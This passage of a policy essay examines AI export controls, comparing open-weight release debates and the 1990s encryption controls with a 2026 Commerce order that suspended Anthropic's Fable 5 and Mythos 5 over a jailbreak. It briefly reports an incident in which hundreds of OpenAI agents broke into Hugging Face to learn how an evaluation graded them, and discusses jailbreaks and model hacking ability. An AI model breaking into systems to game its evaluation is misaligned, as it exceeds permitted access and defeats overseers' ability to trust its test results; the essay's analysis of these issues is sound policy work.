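The 2026 models' hacking abilities apply to ordinary software, which Shevlane and Dafoe had used as their example of something easy to repair. This is partly reassuring, because a patch works just as well on a flaw found by a model. But when a flaw is published, the software company knows exactly what to fix, whereas a published model that finds flaws only gives the company a chance to find them before attackers do. The model also gives people who could never have written an exploit the skill to attempt an attack.

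The number of flaws matters too, because each patch protects only the organisations that install it. Large technology companies can probably keep up, but a small hospital with old equipment may not, which would leave its network open to attacks that exploit known flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that automated discovery of flaws tends to favour defenders, and that restricting it would be counterproductive unless the balance changed. They have since changed their position. In their latest restatement, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026), they call it plausible that advances in AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, will upset the balance. They aren't certain, but they see enough evidence to call for urgent action. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

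The early-2024 finding of low risk assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers. Anthropic helped make that true by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. If it had published the weights instead, attackers would have had the same tool at the same time. The case for openness is therefore stronger after a period of restricted access, which supports delaying some releases but not banning them permanently.

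### Liability, screening and faster repair

Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They were responding partly to an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that this and similar incidents happened during development and testing, before the public had the models. Rules that begin when a model goes on sale would have come too late.

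Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of that criticism. They say their original essay paid too little attention to dangers during development and was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want standards for how companies organise their safety work, and more research on controlling agents. Such standards would regulate development by governing how companies contain their agents, not which models they may train or publish.

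Liability is harder to apply to open weights because the developer can't see or stop what users do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* warns that developers of open models could find it impossible to comply with a duty to control later uses. The person or company running the model is a more sensible target for liability. This works well against a business with money and a known address, but poorly against an anonymous gang abroad. Even when the defendant can be found and can pay, a victim may struggle to prove that the model caused the harm.

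Criminal law can also target the intent to cause harm. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have banned distributing bomb-making instructions online. The version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. A comparable AI law would punish someone who adapted a general model for extortionists, but not the model's original developer.

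For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would put the main controls on the physical supplies an attacker needs. Instructions from a chatbot don't provide materials, specialised equipment or practical laboratory skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for ways round the checks. These measures work equally well whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

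To defend against cyberattacks, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products. It cites the early internet, when software companies and security experts responded to worms with better testing and patching, and nobody restricted access to computers. But it concedes that the transition was painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

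This programme needs money from legislators and cooperation among many agencies, which is its practical weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for either, and that this makes restricting a few companies look attractive. They want to fix ordinary policymaking instead. That is a reasonable long-term answer, but the programme can't help hospitals defend themselves until Congress funds it.

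### US advice on open weights

NTIA's July 2024 report was the US government's most detailed endorsement of waiting for evidence before restricting open-weight models. It drew on 332 public comments and recommended that officials monitor the models in the meantime. NTIA found that no model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did, and it considered the added cyber risk unclear. Both findings concern models that are now more than two years old.

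Under NTIA's plan, officials would choose warning signs for each risk and set a threshold for action. They would also measure the "policymaking runway", the time between when a new ability appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open one. If the danger crossed a threshold, the government could require a licence before release or allow only hosted access. NTIA said the government did not yet have the capacity for much of this monitoring. It also warned that evidence for a restriction might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models.

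Official policy continued to favour open models for some time. The January 2025 export rule exempted open weights, and the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encouraged developers to release them. The voluntary review that Trump set up in June 2026 covers only closed models. But by July, according to Masnick, the administration had considered banning or limiting open-weight models, which prompted the industry letter. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Monitoring also remained unfinished. After the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, Lawfare urged the administration to standardise how it evaluates open models, which is close to what NTIA had recommended two years earlier.

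### Harm that arrives before the defence

The main objection to open development is that some harms could occur before there is a defence against them. In 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepted that AI might one day protect people from other AI, but described the available defences as underdeveloped and hard to deploy across society. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, critics of open weights argued that an open model of similar strength would arrive before the world had repaired its software. A new virus could be worse, since vaccines take time to develop and there is still no vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV.

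*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, replies that people also feared GPT-2, and that restricting open models could leave defenders less prepared. The GPT-2 comparison is the less convincing point, because a false alarm about a weak model is little evidence about the risks of one as strong as Mythos Preview.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, so governments should concentrate on preparing for its arrival. But a software company needs about that long to fix the worst flaws in its products, so their argument supports a short delay as much as openness. The case for a short delay is weaker for hospitals and power grids, which may need years to fix theirs.

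For biology, supporters of openness can best answer the objection by saying that an attacker still has to get through the physical steps. This answer holds as long as every supplier attackers can find screens its orders. A failure would do far more harm than an unpatched program. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis also supports caution here, because publication does little to help defenders if no good remedy exists.

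In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if anyone built one. They therefore advise governments to promote open releases "cautiously" and to be ready to change course. Changing course would affect only models that developers had not yet released.

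## What happened when encryption was on the munitions list

Until late 1996, American law treated most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. The controls slowed the spread of encryption for some years, but they also weakened Americans' security, and some of that weakness remained in 2015. This record doesn't fully support opponents of AI controls, who often cite the resulting dispute, known as the Crypto Wars, as proof that governments can't stop software from spreading.

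### Why encryption was listed

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. In the United States, strong computerised encryption began as a military and intelligence tool. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want American companies to supply strong encryption to the people it listened to.

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study of American encryption policy, identifies two purposes behind the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted would eventually block their access to many messages. The other was to watch and influence the industry, since a company that wanted a licence had to show the government how its product worked.

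The State Department decided each application for an export licence, with advice from the NSA. It had no deadline, could refuse on very general grounds and did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold similar products. Courts could not review its decisions. Commerce Department rules were less strict on all these points, so companies tried to get their products moved to Commerce's control. Banks could get encryption of any strength for financial transactions, and the foreign offices of American companies could usually get a licence for strong products.

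For ordinary software, the limit was a 40-bit key. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, too few to be secure by the mid-1990s. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried them all in 15 days. The government's own standard for unclassified data used 56-bit keys, and trying all of those at the same speed would have taken about 2,700 years. The National Research Council looked for an analytical reason for choosing 40 bits, found none, and thought the figure was probably a political compromise.

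### From PGP to the end of most licensing

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Someone else posted it to an internet newsgroup, where foreigners could copy it, and by 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The National Research Council thought officials' real concern was the program's popularity, since 20 million copies of a good encryption program abroad might pose a threat that two copies plausibly would not. Export law did not mention the number of users, so the government had to rely on the law's broad language about encryption.

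Officials treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* contained printed source code, the form of a program that people write and read, and the American edition came with the same code on a floppy disk. When Philip Karn asked for a ruling, the State Department let him export the book but not the disk. Cryptographers objected that terrorists could simply type in the code from the book. The National Research Council saw some logic in the decision, because typing takes effort and introduces errors, and several small obstacles can add up to a useful barrier. Still, it concluded that the system looked "manifestly ridiculous" when pushed to an extreme. In 1997 PGP's supporters used this distinction to export the program's source code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program.

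The Clinton administration moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that many of the old conditions still applied, and that officials still did not have to consider whether foreign companies sold equivalent products. Companies could now export 56-bit products, but only if they promised to develop "key recovery" within two years, a system in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. Business and privacy groups objected, and foreign competitors told customers that all American encryption had a back door.

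In 1998 the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. That July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a purpose-built machine to break a 56-bit key in less than three days.

In June 1999 William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told a U.S. Senate hearing that a bill to free encryption products of up to 64 bits from those controls went further than the administration could accept. Three months later the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that it accused of supporting terrorism. The new rules came out in January 2000 and kept some review and reporting requirements. By then Congress was considering several bills to loosen the controls, and a federal appeals court had held that licensing encryption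 source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

### Foreign products and lost sales

Critics said the controls were pointless because people abroad already made encryption products. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. A larger problem is that the count doesn't show how many people used the products.

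The National Research Council had examined some foreign products three years earlier, mostly by reading their brochures and manuals. One British product accepted a one-character key. Stand-alone American products were not necessarily better than foreign ones, but American companies had an advantage in building encryption into software that people already used. A 1996 government study found no foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption.

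Foreign companies could still use the controls to enter a market. The German firm Brokat sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Hoffman and colleagues cite an official advisory group's finding that within about four years Brokat had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies had lost much more than encryption sales.

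Nobody produced a reliable figure for the total sales American companies lost because of the export controls. One industry group reported known losses of $160 million for 1993, while another expected the controls to put $30 billion to $60 billion of computer-system sales at risk in 2000. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum. Losses were hard to measure because a foreign customer who expects licensing trouble may never ask an American company for a bid, and a customer who chooses a foreign product may do so because it is cheaper.

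The controls also weakened security inside the United States, where people could legally use any encryption. Companies disliked supporting two versions of a product, so they often sold everyone the exportable one. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser in shops and a weak one to download, and many more Americans used the download. The FBI told the National Research Council that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption in the United States.

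### What the delay was worth

The government's case rested on what the NSA learned from messages it could still read. William Crowell, the agency's deputy director, told a House committee in 1997 that analysing foreign communications had helped shorten global wars and avert regional ones. Speed also mattered, because a warning is useless if analysts decipher it after the attack. Crowell's successor, Barbara McNamara, told Congress that lifting the controls would prevent the timely gathering of intelligence, according to the USIS Washington File's *NSA Official on Encryption Export Control Legislation* (1999).

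The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign competitors offered encryption built into ordinary software. But Americans weren't using much encryption either, so part of the delay was probably because people generally didn't care much about security. The controls also did little against major powers, which designed their own ciphers, some of them practically unbreakable. The NSA's gains must have come mainly from targets that relied on commercial software, such as smaller governments and companies.

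The NSA gained some years of easier access, but the public can't judge how useful that access was because the agency did not publish what it learned from it. No one in the 1990s could have accounted for all the harm either, since some of it appeared much later.

### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

A browser and a website start a secure connection by agreeing on a method of encryption. In the 1990s engineers included weak "export-grade" methods in the standard protocol so their products could meet American export rules. Many companies left these methods in their software after the rules changed. Experts thought this was harmless, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Attack of the week* (2015), because modern browsers weren't supposed to request the weak methods, almost no websites were thought to offer them, and breaking a new 512-bit key for every connection seemed too much work.

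In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website changes the browser's request to one for export-grade encryption. The site sends back a 512-bit key, and a bug makes the browser accept it. The attacker can then break the key and read or alter the traffic. Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome had such bugs. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates would accept export-grade encryption, as would 9.6% of the million most popular domains. The news site LWN noted that the NSA's website was among those affected.

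A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it worked against every modern browser. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found that 8.4% of the top million domains were vulnerable. Many sites used the same 512-bit prime number to agree on keys. The researchers did the slow part of the calculation once, for the most common prime, and could then attack connections to 80% of the servers that accepted this export-grade method.

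These scans measured how many sites were exposed, not how many criminals had exploited the weakness. Software companies share the blame, since they could have removed the weak methods years earlier. But those methods were there because of the export rules, and they endangered people who thought they were using strong encryption. When a government requires a weakened product, the weakness can remain in use long after the requirement is dropped.

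### The 2013 control on hacking tools

Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so it is a poor match for AI models that can break into computers. Spyware is a closer match. In December 2013, after companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the Wassenaar countries added controls on systems for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", and on the technology for developing it. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then extracts or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions.

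A researcher's exploit does the same things to prove that a flaw is real. An explanation of how to develop an exploit could count as controlled technology under the new entries, although the exploit itself was not controlled. A researcher might therefore need a licence to send that explanation to a software company in another country when reporting a flaw. A security team might also need one to share details of an ongoing attack with colleagues abroad.

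In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft American version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software and received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. It did not adopt the draft, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar with help from outside experts. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report software flaws or respond to cyberattacks. The United States published its own version, with those exemptions, in October 2021.

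The drafters had defined attack tools by what they do, so the definition also covered defenders' tools that do the same things. Negotiators were able to fix this by exempting particular purposes, because a flaw report has a known sender, recipient and reason. Similar exemptions could work for an AI model shared with selected security teams, but a developer that sells a model to everyone can't know each customer's purpose in advance.

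### How far a frontier model resembles encryption

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open-weight models resemble encryption more than centrifuges because anyone can copy them, and that the encryption controls failed for this reason. It is right that the models are easy to copy, even though a frontier model is much larger than encryption software. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which a company with a fast connection can download.

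The comparison is much weaker on the cost of making a substitute. A skilled programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published algorithm, which helps explain why 35 foreign countries had encryption products by 1999, but a textbook is not enough to rebuild a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. Far fewer places can therefore produce a substitute for a controlled model, although one company that publishes its weights can supply everyone else.

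Computing power also limits who can use a copy. PGP ran on a home computer, while the largest models need servers full of advanced chips. Someone with a copy of such a model must still get access to those chips, which is a more serious obstacle than typing in the code from Schneier's book, though it shrinks as smaller models improve.

Closed models differ more than open ones from encryption software in how many people hold copies. Once PGP was on the internet, anyone could keep a copy, and nobody could take it back. A closed model stays with its developer and a few authorised hosts, who can stop serving a customer at any time. Export rules are awkward to apply to such a service, as Hoefer notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), but cutting off access is still far easier than recalling a program.

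Leaks matter more for a dangerous AI model than they did for encryption. The encryption controls could work even if a few copies got abroad, because the NSA was worried about mass use. A single copy of a model that writes exploits could do serious damage if a criminal gang had the chips to run it. Controls on such a model therefore have to be much tighter than those on encryption. Leaky controls gained the NSA years, but that is little evidence that they would work for AI.

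Governments have better grounds for controlling some AI models than they had for controlling encryption, because a model's hacking ability helps attackers as well as defenders. Strong encryption made a bank safer and mainly hindered the spies and police who wanted to read its messages. Still, the damage that the encryption rules did at home is a useful warning. Hospitals in Europe and America run much of the same software, so if a rule keeps the best model from European defenders, flaws they might have found stay unfixed in American hospitals too.

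The 40-bit limit also shows how technical thresholds can become outdated. It stayed in place after a student could break 40-bit encryption, just as a limit of 10²⁶ training operations would now miss some leading models. Unclear licensing rules also did harm, because companies could not tell which products would be approved. One company told the National Research Council that it had removed all encryption from a product, including features it could have exported freely. Others would not criticise the rules openly because they feared it would hurt their next licence application.

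## What happened when two deployed models were put under export control

In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two hosted models for every user in the world within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. Nobody could have withdrawn PGP this way after its release. The United States had never before used export controls to stop people from using a commercial AI model, and the controls lasted 18 days.

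### From the letter to the withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person, including deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

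The order left Americans free to use both models. But they lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

A second letter followed on 26 June. Its terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had the stronger safeguards, probably because officials could vet a list of named institutions, whereas almost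 anyone could open a Fable account.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that under the terms in Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The company's own list of commitments is longer, though some of it continues earlier cooperation. Anthropic will give officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and its staff will help them test the model and its safeguards. It will also report significant jailbreaks quickly, show officials its threat reports before publication, and set aside computing power for government research.

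The department had used an export rule to get those commitments, which concern safety testing rather than anyone's nationality or where a model's answers go. The department's influence also outlasted the licence requirement, since Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

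Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much the jailbreak mattered.

Rozenshtein presents both the company's account and the government's, which came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and turned to export controls only after it refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

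Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. By 30 June the company had disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

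Anthropic tested its own product, so its results need outside confirmation. Its claims are at least specific enough to check, because other people can use the models it named, and Amazon, which made the original finding, took part in the review. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had alarmed officials. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a congresswoman asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job.

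Britain's AI Security Institute might have given an independent opinion. It was evaluating the models when the order cut off its access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The government's concern about Fable 5's safeguards is a stronger argument than the one about a cyber weapon. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards added, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A gap in those safeguards within three days of release was therefore worrying, even if nothing dangerous got through. Anthropic replied that nobody can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and that recalling a model over each narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry. It then trained a filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also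 blocks more harmless programming requests. Officials were right that a fix was possible, but that doesn't show the gap justified a worldwide shutdown.

Officials may have had a second concern. Semafor reported that they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Lutnick's second letter says the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that a legitimate customer will pass something on. That is a much more normal reason for an export control than a jailbreak. It would have justified a narrow order about certain Mythos partners, but hardly one that also cut off Fable 5 users such as Canadian lawyers and French students.

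### The two authorities in the letter

The June order was an is-informed letter, which BIS more often uses to stop a company selling chips to particular Chinese customers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal authorities the letter cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation that lets officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

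The letter covered all foreigners worldwide, although the regulation covers only a short list of countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give officials a factual basis for fearing such uses, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* likewise says that this type of letter is familiar but that its breadth is unprecedented.

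The government could reply that if a company cannot tell a Canadian customer from a Chinese officer using a false name, it has to exclude both. But the officer could also pose as an American, and the order did not restrict Americans.

The statute has no list of countries, so it suits a worldwide control better, but it may require a slower process. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They read the statute as requiring interagency review and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and asked whether the department had done either. In July, Kessler told a House hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but don't have to approve is-informed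 letters.

Kessler's answer is convincing for the military-intelligence regulation, which provides for such letters, but less so for the statute. If the four members read the law correctly, the department used the regulation to act quickly and the statute to apply the controls worldwide, without meeting the conditions of both.

### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Neither authority helps the government unless Anthropic was exporting something. The letter treated each model as the export, and it covered both sending the model abroad and "releasing" it to foreigners in the United States. But a person who uses Fable 5 types a request and gets text back. The weights stay on the server, and the user doesn't see them or the source code.

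BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export, if no technology or source code is transferred. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, all of which are still on its website, according to Mayer Brown. In 2016 BIS added that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release, because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review concludes that it takes "a considerable stretch" to call a chatbot's reply a release of the chatbot.

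The rules on object code support the same conclusion. Object code is the version of a program that a computer runs, and people can't easily read it. With a lot of effort, a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from it. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. If BIS doesn't count handing over a whole program in object code as a release, even though someone might reconstruct its source, it is hard to see why answering one question should count. This comparison only helps with foreigners inside the United States, because a separate rule covers sending software abroad. For users abroad, Anthropic would rely on the cloud opinions.

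The government's best counter-argument is distillation, which lets an outsider with ordinary access to a model copy some of its abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this to its models, so it is badly placed to argue that ordinary access transfers no technology.

However, the risk of distillation does not fully justify the order. Distillation requires collecting answers in bulk, so it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but not a ban that stops foreigners from asking even one question. It also has little to do with the jailbreak, which alarmed officials because of what a single user might do with the answers.

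Rozenshtein's theory that some answers are controlled technology would avoid the problem, since a user clearly receives the answer. But the letter named the models rather than particular answers, and it did not identify which controlled items the answers might help someone build. A user's ability to get future answers also looks like the "potential access" that BIS says is not a release.

Even the model's status as a controlled item is uncertain. Information counts as technology under export law only in relation to some other item, and the letter identified none. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The control-list entry for weights was unenforced but still formally in effect in June. It would not have helped, because it put no new restrictions on hosted access.

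Anthropic had a possible defence in the exclusion for published software, which Harvard Law Review calls "a plausible out". This defence may be risky because it conflicts with the company's main argument, that answering prompts doesn't release the model to anyone. If that is right, the model hasn't been published by answering millions of prompts.

The president's sanctions powers are broader in one respect, since the Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But a law limits these powers by protecting the exchange of "informational materials" with foreigners, which might include a chatbot's answers. The sanctions office also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter, so it could not have acted the same way on a Friday evening.

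### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on the legislative tracking site The Lobby. The bill would have given the government a much stronger legal basis for the controls. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that it would require foreign entities to have a licence before using controlled items through a cloud network or similar system.

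The House wanted to close the gap in the law on remote use, which mattered most for chips because a Chinese company that could not buy one could still rent time on one. IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the sponsors of a related bill, the Cloud Security Act, objected to the same gap in June. Their bill would let cloud companies report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department.

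The Senate moved more slowly. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, another tracking page, still listed the House bill in the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026. Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

Mayer Brown treats the House vote as a sign that BIS lacks power over remote access. The vote is reasonable evidence but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have, and one chamber can't settle what a 2018 law means. Under the bill, Commerce would still have to show that a model is a controlled item and decide, without guidance from the bill, which models are dangerous enough to need a licence.

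BIS addressed rented chips another way in November 2026, with a regulation against China's remote access to advanced computing. Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) discusses this regulation. Chips are physical items already on the control list, so the regulation doesn't settle whether querying a model counts as receiving an export.

### Staff, customers and a lawsuit

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 until the controls ended on 30 June. Rozenshtein warned at the time that it might exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak. He thought such a rule would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad in the longer term.

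Foreign governments lost access along with everyone else, and some had been using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* also quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". The partial authorisation on 26 June did not ease this worry, since it went to American institutions.

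AI companies and their customers now need to know their users' nationality. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Another law firm's note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised business customers to consider whether they needed ways to check the nationality of their own users. Such checks could allow a future order to be more precise, but hundreds of millions of people might then have to show a passport to use a chatbot.

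Nobody has publicly identified an attack that the shutdown prevented. This is weak evidence against the shutdown, since a prevented attack may leave no trace, while the shutdown's drawbacks are easier to see.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. On 23 June, Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington, in a case to which Anthropic was not a party. It asked the judge to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded both the export-control statute and the sanctions law.

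Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which ended the harm the company wanted stopped. The press has reported no ruling in the case. Similarly, when inventors challenged a secrecy order in 2014, the government lifted it and the judge never decided whether it was constitutional. Anthropic did not sue over the export order, and HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get companies a faster and better result than litigation. That is probably good advice for a company losing customers every day, but when companies follow it, officials can use a doubtful legal theory repeatedly without having to defend it in court.

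### A power without a published standard

Officials have since described the order as an example to other companies. At the July hearing, according to S&P Global, Kessler said AI developers now know that his bureau can restrict their models if they stay out of the voluntary review scheme that President Trump set up on 2 June. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said yes when an interviewer asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent. He also said the government imposed the controls within two hours of Anthropic declining to withdraw its model.

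Michael doesn't run the export-control system, so his remarks are not the Commerce Department's legal position. They are still awkward for the department because the regulation in the June letter concerns foreign military intelligence, not whether an American company does as officials ask. The next company to challenge such an order would surely quote him. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the order amounted to the mandatory approval that the June scheme had disclaimed.

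The department can act fast, but it has not told developers what would make it act. The four House members asked Lutnick what evidence he had used, whether other public models had the same ability, what would persuade him to lift the order, and who would decide. Without answers, other developers could not tell from the June letter whether their own models would face a similar order.

Anthropic admits that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is either. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has proposed scoring each one on four points:

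- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic had just lost a dispute with the government and has an obvious interest in a scale that makes its own case look minor, but a rough scale would still have forced both sides to be specific about the threat. Mayer Brown suggests a more formal approach, in which BIS could publish technical thresholds for every developer under the control list's holding category for newly identified technologies.

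Some people suspect that the export order had little to do with safety. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In that separate dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A divided appeals court panel in Washington has nevertheless allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, and the company has asked for a rehearing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

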